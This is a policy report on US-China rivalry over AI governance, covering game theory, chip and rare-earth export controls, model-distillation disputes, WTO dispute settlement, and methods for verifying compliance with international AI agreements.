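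Governments can compare their AI frameworks as a simpler first step than mutual recognition. In 2023 Singapore and the United States published a comparison of their voluntary frameworks, showing which parts matched. A company that had followed the American framework could see what it still had to do to follow Singapore's. The comparison did not oblige either government to accept the other's findings.

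Trade rules can also improve safety laws. WTO members must notify the TBT Committee of many draft product regulations, so foreign engineers and officials can point out mistakes while they can still be corrected. The USMCA requires regulators who obtain source code to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A similar requirement could make developers more willing to give evaluators access to an unreleased model.

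If a common test missed a model's dangerous ability, the model could enter every participating market with a certificate. Each country would therefore need the right to suspend a model quickly when new evidence appeared. It would also have to share that evidence so that the others could check whether the suspension was justified.

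## How does rivalry get in the way of agreement?

Two governments can both want a norm and still fail to adopt it. Each may doubt that the other will keep its word, or may care more about staying ahead of the other than about its own gains. A simple game shows how these problems differ.

### A game about trust

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to make their developers follow a costly safety norm. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for each government.

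| | China cooperates | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cooperates | 4 each | United States 0, China 3 |
| The United States refuses | United States 3, China 0 | 2 each |

A country that cooperates alone gets 0 because it bears the costs while its rival carries on as before. The rival gets 3, which is more than the 2 it would get if neither cooperated but less than the 4 it would get if both followed the norm.

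Suppose the United States believes China will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 4p to the United States on average, while refusing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperating is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which requires p to exceed two-thirds. A government that is 60% confident its rival will cooperate should therefore refuse, even though joint cooperation would be best for both.

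Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Reassurance can solve it, because each side wants to cooperate once it is confident enough that the other will.

### When staying ahead matters more

Governments also care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. We can include this in the game by subtracting k times the rival's score from each government's own score. If k is 0, a government ignores its rival's score. If k is 1, it cares only about the difference between the two scores.

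| Outcome | Score for the United States | Score if k is ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 − 4k | 2 |
| Only China cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Neither cooperates | 2 − 2k | 1 |
| Only the United States cooperates | −3k | −1.5 |

If China cooperates, the United States does better by refusing when k is above one quarter, because 3 is then greater than 4 − 4k. If China refuses, the United States does better by refusing too, whatever the value of k. So above one quarter, even complete confidence that China will cooperate would not give the United States a reason to do the same. When k is between one quarter and 1, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by refusing but both prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal, because 4 − 4k is greater than 2 − 2k.

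A little rivalry makes cooperation harder even when it does not create a prisoner's dilemma. If k is 0.1, Washington needs to be about 78% sure that China will cooperate before cooperating is its better choice, compared with 67% when k is 0.

Some norms avoid both problems. A government gains from keeping humans in charge of its nuclear launches, or from recognising electronic signatures, even if its rival does neither. Incident notices and safeguards against engineered pathogens resemble the trust game. A warning does little to help the recipient build better models, but a government that sends warnings and never receives any will feel exposed.

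Limits on self-improving AI, open-weight models and cyber operations are closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because a government could take the lead by ignoring them while its rival obeyed. Testing before release can fit either version, depending on whether governments also exchange the results.

Nobody can measure k, and it probably varies from issue to issue. But a government that gives up sales to slow its rival is acting as if k were above zero.

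### Chips and rare earths

An export control is a legal restriction on selling specified goods, software or technology abroad. American export controls on AI chips cost American companies sales in a large market. China has replied with export controls on minerals that American manufacturers need.

| Export control | Began | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on selling its best AI chips to China | October 2022 | In force |
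| US case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | January 2026 | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| US limits on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies | November 2026 | In force, with public comments open until 19 January |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods that contain them | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
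| Chinese ban on selling the US gallium, germanium and antimony | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

Washington loosened its chip controls before tightening them again. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which is powerful but a generation behind the company's best. The next month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming it would refuse such sales and began judging each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It approved ten Chinese buyers.

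Beijing then held back the imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

Chinese companies needed computing power that Nvidia could supply, so Beijing gave up an immediate benefit when it refused the chips. It did so partly to depend less on American technology. A government that fears losing supplies later may refuse them now without wishing its rival any harm. A credible promise of steady supply would help to solve this problem of trust.

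The November rule restricts the main legal way around the chip ban, which was renting American chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Roughly 750 H200s would reach that limit.

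Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after Washington announced its data-center chip rule.

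China's leverage lies in materials. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Its October 2025 controls extended to products made outside China with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares their reach to that of American chip controls.

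Beijing suspended the October rare earth controls a month later, for one year, as part of a trade truce. When the year ended, it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Companies can't rely much on such a short extension when deciding where to build a factory.

Some smaller disputes have damaged arrangements that common norms would need. In August 2026 China blacklisted an American testing laboratory and stopped using American agencies to inspect factories for its product certificates. Gupta (2026), in *Xi-Trump September Summit*, describes these steps as retaliation for American measures that included keeping a Chinese-owned car brand off US roads. The dispute was not about AI, but countries would have to accept this kind of foreign inspection to recognise each other's AI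 tests.

### The dispute over copied models

In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese firms of distilling American models. Two months later, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far. According to ICAS, Alibaba then told its employees to stop using Anthropic's coding tool, and China's industry ministry warned that the tool had a security flaw. Distillation is not illegal, but doing it without permission breaks the developers' terms of service.

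Reuters has gathered evidence independent of the American companies' claims. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the outputs of American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Such documents can't easily show how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copying and how much from its developers' own work.

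*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer for distillation. American companies acted sooner. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes a model's reasoning harder to extract. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that such barriers and the chip rule are delaying Chinese models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

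Copying also weakens the chip controls, because a developer that learns from a stronger model needs less computing power of its own. This gives the US government a reason to restrict access to models as well as chips, and in June it suspended exports of Claude Fable 5. But the November chip rule abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created. American policy is now much more detailed on chips than on models, and foreign customers have little basis to predict the next suspension.

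The dispute makes safety testing harder too. To find out whether a model will help build a weapon, an evaluator may have to ask it many thousands of questions in different ways. A competitor collecting training data does much the same, so an American company would have good reason to block a Chinese evaluator who did this, even if the evaluator's purpose was honest.

### How the United States binds other countries

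Both powers want other countries to use their technology, so each has an interest in rules that favour its own suppliers. In January 2025 the Biden administration called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" (White House, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Under its AI Diffusion Rule, it proposed to sort countries into three tiers with different access to chips and some models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, complaining that it would have downgraded dozens of countries to the second tier, according to the research firm Kharon.

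President Trump kept the aim but changed the method. His July 2025 executive order set up a programme to export complete AI packages, in which a group of American companies offers chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications together. The government can support the sale with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The buyer gets a working system from one source but may later find it hard to replace one part with a Chinese product.

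The export programme conflicts with the export controls. As ICAS observes, the more widely American companies sell access to their models, the more chances competitors have to distil them. Chips sold abroad can also end up in China. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Washington cited the risk of diversion when it imposed licence requirements in November on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their purchases are reported. An Indonesian cloud company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Jakarta without one. The risk is real, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or have their companies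 blacklisted, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Trade deals are another way to influence partners. Malaysia's reciprocal trade agreement with the United States, signed on 26 October 2025, requires Malaysia to consult Washington before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country that jeopardises essential American interests. If Malaysia signs a new free trade agreement with such a country and consultations fail, the United States can end its own agreement with Malaysia and restore the tariff it announced in April 2025. The text does not name China or define essential American interests.

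The clause on digital agreements is weaker than a ban, because Malaysia has to consult but does not need permission. The tariff threat has weakened since the US Supreme Court later struck down the tariffs that Washington would have restored, although the administration has been replacing them under other laws. Two days after the American deal, Malaysia and its partners in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed an upgraded trade agreement with China that includes a chapter on the digital economy. Signing it did not breach the American deal, which was not yet in force, but it shows that Malaysia did not intend to choose one side.

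Even a duty to consult can discourage common norms. A Malaysian minister considering an agreement on data or AI testing with China would have to weigh its benefits against the risk of an American tariff. The other parties would not know how much of their agreement Washington might oppose.

### How China binds other countries

China's open-weight models give customers more freedom than American subscriptions because no supplier can switch the models off. ICAS contrasts China's emphasis on low cost and wide adoption with an American approach based on trusted networks and managed access. But customers still depend on Chinese developers for new versions, and a company whose engineers are trained on one family of models may not want to change.

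Infrastructure commits a buyer for longer. Chinese state banks lend for networks and data centres, and their cheapest loans usually require a Chinese contractor. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and its president ordered the government to move its data there. Senegal gained a facility on its own territory that it might otherwise have waited years for, but replacing Huawei would mean paying for new equipment while still repaying the loan.

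China's data rules also reach beyond its borders. Under its Data Security Law of 2021, an organisation in China may not give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval. If a Chinese model caused an accident in Brazil, Brazilian investigators might need Beijing's consent to obtain the developer's records. In the United States, a 2018 law lets American investigators demand data that American companies store abroad.

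European companies are exposed to restrictions from both powers. The Dutch company ASML has been unable to sell its most advanced chip-printing machines to China since 2019, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. China's suspended controls on foreign goods containing its rare earths would also affect European manufacturers if revived. These pressures give the EU a reason to want common rules, but also to spend money on becoming less dependent.

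### Politics at home

A government's promise is worth less if the next government may cancel it. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States announced a worldwide licensing system for chips, abandoned it, made it easier to sell one powerful chip to China, and then restricted chip rentals. A formal treaty would be harder to reverse, but two-thirds of the US Senate must approve it. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can end it.

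The parties agree more than the reversals suggest. The Australian Institute of International Affairs finds that there is more continuity between administrations than people often assume, because all of them have wanted to compete with China. A Chinese negotiator can therefore expect the rivalry to continue, without being sure which concessions will last.

Departments within one administration can also disagree. The head of the export control bureau pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet the bureau said its restrictive November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

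China's policies have been steadier, but Beijing also has competing aims. China's internet companies wanted American chips when the government wanted them to buy Chinese ones. The government can overrule these companies with less public argument than in Washington, so its decisions are quicker and harder for outsiders to predict.

Many people in both countries believe that slowing down would hand the lead to the rival. Asia Times reports that Trump said of AI in July, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win." A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* argued that Washington no longer expected to knock China out of the race but wanted to preserve its own advantage as long as possible. That suspicion helps explain why Beijing distrusts American calls to slow down.

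This belief is reasonable for a long pause that only one side observes, but much less convincing for a short test. If American models are about seven months ahead, a 30-day test before release would use up roughly a seventh of that lead, or almost none of it if China imposed the same delay.

Members of Congress distrust both China and the officials who deal with it. The House has passed a bill extending export controls to rented computing power. According to ABC News, senators have proposed reviewing licences for chip sales to China and having the Commerce Department track chips after sale. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) argues that the government should refuse Chinese trade and investment proposals by default, unless they pose no security risk or one it can fully control. Harding also reports that the American delegation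 had to throw away everything it acquired in Beijing in May, probably for fear of espionage.

Leaders who compromise also risk looking weak. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) judged that Trump had gained little from three summits while Xi had strengthened his position. Judging summits by which side gained more leaves little room for an agreement that serves both countries equally well.

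### Can rivalry help?

Some people argue that rivalry can make agreement easier, because rivals have most to fear from an accident and suffer when trade becomes unpredictable. The game supports the point about accidents. If an escaped AI model could hurt both countries, including one that had refused to follow the norm, the score when neither cooperates might fall from 2 to 1, and the score for refusing alone from 3 to 2. Cooperation would then pay once the chance that the rival cooperates exceeded one third, and refusing would be better whatever the rival did only once k passed one half.

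This works fully only if the danger threatens the country that refuses. If the score fell only for joint refusal, governments would need less trust, but refusing would still always be better once k passed one quarter. Engineered pathogens and escaped models meet this condition better than cyberattacks that a government controls.

Events in 2026 partly support the argument. The United States and China agreed to set up the incident channel while competing hard over chips. Bessent said in November that their understanding on human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. But these promises require little of either country, so they show only that rivals can agree when k is low or the sacrifice is small.

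Mutual dependence has also restrained both governments, and each has avoided a confrontation that would have hurt its own economy. In 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in a deal that eased China's limits on rare earths. In April 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned five Chinese oil refiners over Iranian crude, and Beijing ordered its state banks to disregard the sanctions. Within weeks, according to Gupta, Beijing was also advising banks not to make new loans to those refiners. Washington later left Chinese banks and refiners off a list of more than 60 new targets.

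But this restraint has produced truces more often than rules. A government that eases a control in exchange for a concession can restore it later, and has reason to when it next wants something. The tariff cuts under discussion cover about $30 billion of imports from each side, all in goods that neither considers strategic. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) found little progress in May on AI, cyber operations, export controls or digital sovereignty. The wish for predictable markets therefore helps most with ordinary trade, such as duty-free software and electronic contracts, and least with advanced chips and models.

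Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives even determined rivals a reason to cooperate. When k is one half, a government that refuses while its rival cooperates gets 3 instead of 2. If the rival then never cooperates again, the government gets 1 instead of 2 in each later round. Cooperation is therefore the better choice as long as there is always a better than even chance of another round. A truce that may lapse in two months makes another round less certain. The threat of retaliation also works only if each government can tell when the other has cheated.

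## How could compliance be checked and enforced?

Governments can usually tell when another country breaks a trade rule. A customs duty or a ban on data exports appears in a published law, and foreign exporters that lose money because of it will complain to their own governments. But if a developer breaches an AI safety norm by skipping a required test or training a model beyond an agreed limit, the evidence may never leave a data centre, and the breach may not harm anyone outside until it is too late to act.

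Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. In the repeated game with k at one half, the rival noticed cheating at once, so cooperation needed only more than a 50% chance of another round. That chance has to exceed about 71% if cheating stays hidden for two rounds, and 84% if it stays hidden for four.

### How a trade case works

On 24 November 2026, WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel to judge additional US duties on Brazilian exports, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A complaining country must first hold consultations, and may request a panel if these do not settle the matter within 60 days (Beijing Review, *WTO Dispute Settlement Process*, 2013). The defending country can block the first request for a panel but not a second.

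The panel, normally three trade specialists, hears both sides and should report within six months. Members then adopt the report, which makes it binding, unless all of them agree to reject it. Before 1995, a single objection could block a ruling. Now, as epravo.cz's *The WTO Dispute Settlement Process* points out, a country that wants to block one must persuade every other member, including its opponent.

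A government that loses a dispute gets a reasonable period to change its law. If it does not, the winner can seek compensation or ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators can limit the retaliation to the value of the trade the winner is losing.

The WTO's official timetable allows nine months from setting up a panel to adopting its report, or 12 with an appeal, according to WKO's *WTO Dispute Settlement Process*. Getting a country to comply can take far longer. The EU complained in January 2019 about American duties on Spanish olives. It won the case, then won a second ruling that the United States had not complied, but received permission to retaliate only in late 2025, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

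### Why appeals stopped

Either side can appeal a panel's legal findings. The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, and in December 2019 two of the last three judges finished their terms.

The United States accuses the WTO's Appellate Body judges of exceeding their mandate, including in cases about American farm subsidies (RFD News, *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*). Kanth reports that 130 members have asked to fill the body's seats. In September 2026 the United States refused for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

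A losing government can therefore suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this in the cases over its 2018 steel tariffs and, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, again in early 2026 with a report on its tax credits. India and Indonesia have done it too. Brazil could win its case and still have no binding ruling.

### Arbitration under the E-Commerce Agreement

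The parties to the E-Commerce Agreement have closed this gap among themselves. Their interim annex, in the text published by the WTO, uses the WTO's procedure but bars appeals to the empty Appellate Body. Appeals go instead to three arbitrators from a pool that the EU, China and other members created in 2020 for their own WTO cases. The arbitrators may rule only on points of law, and their award is final. They have 90 days to decide, unless the two sides agree to extend the deadline.

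Suppose the E-Commerce Agreement is in force and Britain charges a duty on software that its residents download from South Korea. South Korea could bring a case, and Britain could not stall it with an appeal that nobody will hear. If Britain lost and kept the duty, South Korea could retaliate. But the annex applies the WTO's retaliation rules as if the E-Commerce Agreement were the only agreement they covered, so South Korea could probably tax British downloads but not raise its tariffs on British cars.

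Britain could leave the agreement on 60 days' notice, which is less time than an appeal may take. The dispute procedure should work well for honest disagreements about what a rule means, and less well against a government that has decided to break one. It does not cover disputes between China and the United States, because the United States has not joined.

### What retaliation can do to a great power

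Retaliation can work when it hurts people whose support the other government needs. In December 2003 President George W. Bush lifted steel tariffs after the WTO ruled against them and the EU threatened duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from states that mattered in the next election.

A small country has much less power to retaliate than a large one. After Antigua and Barbuda won its case against the United States over online gambling, arbitrators in 2007 allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. Antigua has not done so, and the United States has not opened its market to Antigua's betting sites. Retaliating with tariffs also raises prices for a country's own consumers. WTO remedies do not normally repay past losses.

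A great power will probably keep a measure it considers vital, even if others retaliate. Rivals can also act without the WTO's permission, as China did with its controls on rare earths. Those controls brought American concessions much faster than a WTO case could have, but no impartial body judged whether they were proportionate.

### What AI inspectors would check

Someone has to detect a breach of an AI norm before anyone can judge or punish it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into four questions: whether a developer has described its work accurately, whether that work follows the rules, whether the developer's known data centres have done any other large-scale work, and whether anyone has a large undeclared data centre. The system is only as reliable as the least reliable of these answers. The study covers work that occupies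 thousands of advanced chips for months, so it largely leaves out small models.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main limit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Who has enough computing power to train a frontier model | Does not show what the chips are doing | In use for large sites |
| On-site inspections | Whether declared chips are present and working | Intrusive and labour-intensive | In use for export controls |
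| Records of computing work | Whether a training run happened as described | Needs computers that both sides trust | Small pilots |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Which programs a chip has run | Each side must trust the chip's design | Several years for new features |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Depends on people's willingness to speak | Could start soon |
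| Intelligence gathering | Undeclared sites and projects | Governments may be unable to share the evidence | In use |

Inspectors could start by counting chips at the factory, since few companies can make advanced AI chips and only three make the special memory those chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

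Chips already in use are harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could place only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with more resources could find more. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), estimates that governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but describes the prospects for sites with only 1,000 chips as uncertain.

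*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) is the most practical guide to inspections. It covers only methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. An inspector would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with official records, test whether the equipment works and confirm the identity of the company's representatives. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too costly for routine use.

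A cheaper method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, though export officials do not yet use it. Even these modest methods would strain BIS, the American export control bureau. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully close its resource gap. They suggest using accredited private auditors, but the accreditation system does not exist yet.

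To record what its chips did, a developer would save its code, its data and copies of the model from different stages of training. An inspector could then rerun a few stages on a trusted computer and compare the results. Power meters would help show whether the recorded work accounted for all the time the chips were running, and network devices could record the data passing between the chips.

Two companies are testing parts of this system. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies stand to gain if governments adopt the technology, and the pilots are tiny compared with a frontier data centre.

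Tamper-resistant chips would have the checks built in. Each chip would run only approved system software and would sign a record of its activity that nobody could alter unnoticed. Nvidia and Huawei have both introduced or announced some of the necessary features. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could defeat current versions.

People can reveal violations that monitoring equipment misses. A frontier project employs many engineers, any of whom might report a violation if the law protected them. Interviews and whistleblowers matter most for a norm that restricts research, since researchers can test an idea without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including automated reviews of code. But staff may be loyal to the project or afraid to speak, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance.

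### How long the technology would take

The Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates what governments could verify now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
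| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The estimates deliberately assume difficult conditions, such as rapid technical progress and sensitive military uses of AI. Separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, though the report says the cost and time of large-scale use remain uncertain. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace the old ones.

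These estimates date from July 2025 and assume an effort that governments have not yet made. However, in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published a paper on how their countries might verify shared commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

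### Three norms compared

Present methods are adequate for some safety norms and inadequate for others.

| Norm | What governments can check today | What they cannot yet check | Are today's methods enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Victims' records, reports from staff, intelligence | Whether a laboratory has kept an internal incident secret | Yes, for most incidents that reach outsiders |
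| Testing duty | Test reports, repeat tests, interviews | Whether the model in use is the one that passed | Yes between friendly countries, partly between rivals |
| Cap on training scale | Large data centres and the owners of most chips | What the chips have been used for | No |

An incident that spreads leaves evidence in other people's computers. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company had records of the intrusion, so a government that had kept quiet about it would have risked exposure. But if a model behaves dangerously in a test and never leaves the laboratory, only the staff may know, so no country can prove that it has had no such incidents.

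An outside laboratory can check compliance with a testing requirement by repeating the tests, if the developer grants access. Baker and colleagues describe a British pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that ran safety tests on protected hardware, which is meant to hide the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Rivals would also want proof that customers were using the same model that was tested. Amodo lists this among the claims its technology could eventually support.

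A cap on training scale is the hardest of the three to verify. During training, an H100 typically performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Satellites can probably find a site of that size. If governments set the cap at 10²⁵, where the EU's special duties normally start, 1,000 chips could reach it in the same time, and a site that small might go unnoticed. Even at a large site, rivals cannot verify a cap until inspectors can tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips can do both.

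### Warheads and chips

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The host country covered the warheads first, so inspectors could confirm the number without learning how the weapons worked.

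Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but they would learn less from the count, because a chip, unlike a warhead, can switch from permitted to forbidden work within hours. Private companies also own millions of chips and rent many of them to customers abroad, whereas armies keep warheads at a limited number of bases. Software is even harder to check, because inspectors can watch a crew destroy a missile, but when a developer deletes a dangerous model, nobody can be sure that no copy remains.

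New START also shows how politics can disrupt inspections. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and never applied to China (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). China broke off nuclear risk talks with the United States in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. But China does not reject foreign inspectors in principle, since it accepts international inspections of its chemical plants, as the United States does.

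### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

An inspector with full access to a data centre could see model weights, customers' data and perhaps military work. The locations of data centres may be easier to disclose than the work inside them, since, as Baker and colleagues point out, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Harack and colleagues propose doing the checks in a neutral data centre that the two countries build and guard together. While a developer trained a model, its equipment would produce a short digital fingerprint of the data and code. The developer would later send the full records, encrypted, to the neutral site, where the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed them. The other country would supply its own secret tests, and only the result, such as a pass or fail, would leave the building.

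Both governments would still have to trust the hardware. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, though the company denied installing any. Beijing would probably be just as suspicious of an American chip that reported on its own activity. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate monitoring devices, because the two countries could build them jointly using older, simpler technology.

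Governments could keep military computers in separate buildings so that inspectors wouldn't need to go near them. This would protect secrets but leave military AI uninspected. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent announced in November would therefore be among the hardest promises to verify.

### What could follow a violation

Most evidence of a violation will be ambiguous at first. An unexplained rise in power use might come from a forbidden training run or a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of particular computers and partial penalties. Governments could also agree that refusing to cooperate is itself a breach.

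If a violation were clear and serious, other countries could stop following the rule themselves, impose sanctions or cut off chip exports. Nuclear inspectors refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto any action there. Enforcing an AI agreement between them would depend on each country's ability to retaliate against the other, as it does with trade rules.

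Delay matters more for AI than for most trade disputes. The olive growers lost sales during the years their case took, but a government that secretly resumed training might have a dangerous new model before anyone could respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) mathematically models a pause in frontier AI development. In the model, the pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As chips improve and accumulate, a country that cheats can overtake the paused models sooner, which gives the other country less time to react and makes adequate monitoring more expensive.

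In Gan's simulation, halving the cost of monitoring lets the pause last until about the 32nd month. That figure depends on uncertain assumptions about costs and technical progress. But if Gan is right that cheaper monitoring only delays the end of a pause, even a well-monitored pause would need an end date or steadily better monitoring.

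## By what routes could common rules be built?

Monitoring can only support a rule that governments have already accepted, and they could agree on one in several ways. The United States and China could write a short text and invite others to join. Smaller states could start an agreement open to everyone. Engineers could write technical standards before diplomats write treaties. Governments could also make access to chips, models or markets depend on safety terms, or negotiate a binding treaty against the most dangerous work. They could try several of these routes at once.

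### A core of two powers

The United States and China could begin with a danger that threatens both, make a rule work between themselves, and then open it to others. A channel for reporting incidents is the obvious place to start. If the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident and how soon to report it, Britain or India could join by accepting the same definitions and naming an office to send and receive reports.

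Siddiqui and colleagues favour dialogue between the United States and China because the two countries account for most of the world's progress in AI. They note that the Trump and Biden administrations were both willing to negotiate with Beijing on a few critical matters. A narrow agreement might therefore survive a change of US administration.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a text drafted by two rivals. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Other governments then negotiated changes.

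Countries outside such a core can object that the states creating the danger are writing the rules for everyone else. India made this objection to the nuclear treaty and has never joined, while France and China stayed out until 1992. But countries without nuclear weapons did influence the text, obtaining an article on disarmament talks and stronger rights to peaceful nuclear technology. In an AI agreement, countries outside the core might ask for access to models and help with testing, and they would have some bargaining power as long as the two powers wanted their signatures.

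### Agreements that smaller states begin

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in 2020. South Korea joined in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026, according to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry in *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*. Eight more economies have applied, including China and Canada, but not the United States or the European Union.

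DEPA consists of 16 modules. Some contain familiar trade rules, such as the duty to accept electronic customs forms (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *DEPA Modules*). Others cover digital identities, small businesses and new technologies. Kommerskollegium's *The digital-only trade agreements* explains that each module has its own glossary and does not refer to the others. A government that joins accepts the whole agreement, but one that stays outside can copy a single module into another treaty or its own law. Hinrich Foundation (2020) argued that DEPA would matter only if more governments joined it or copied its modules.

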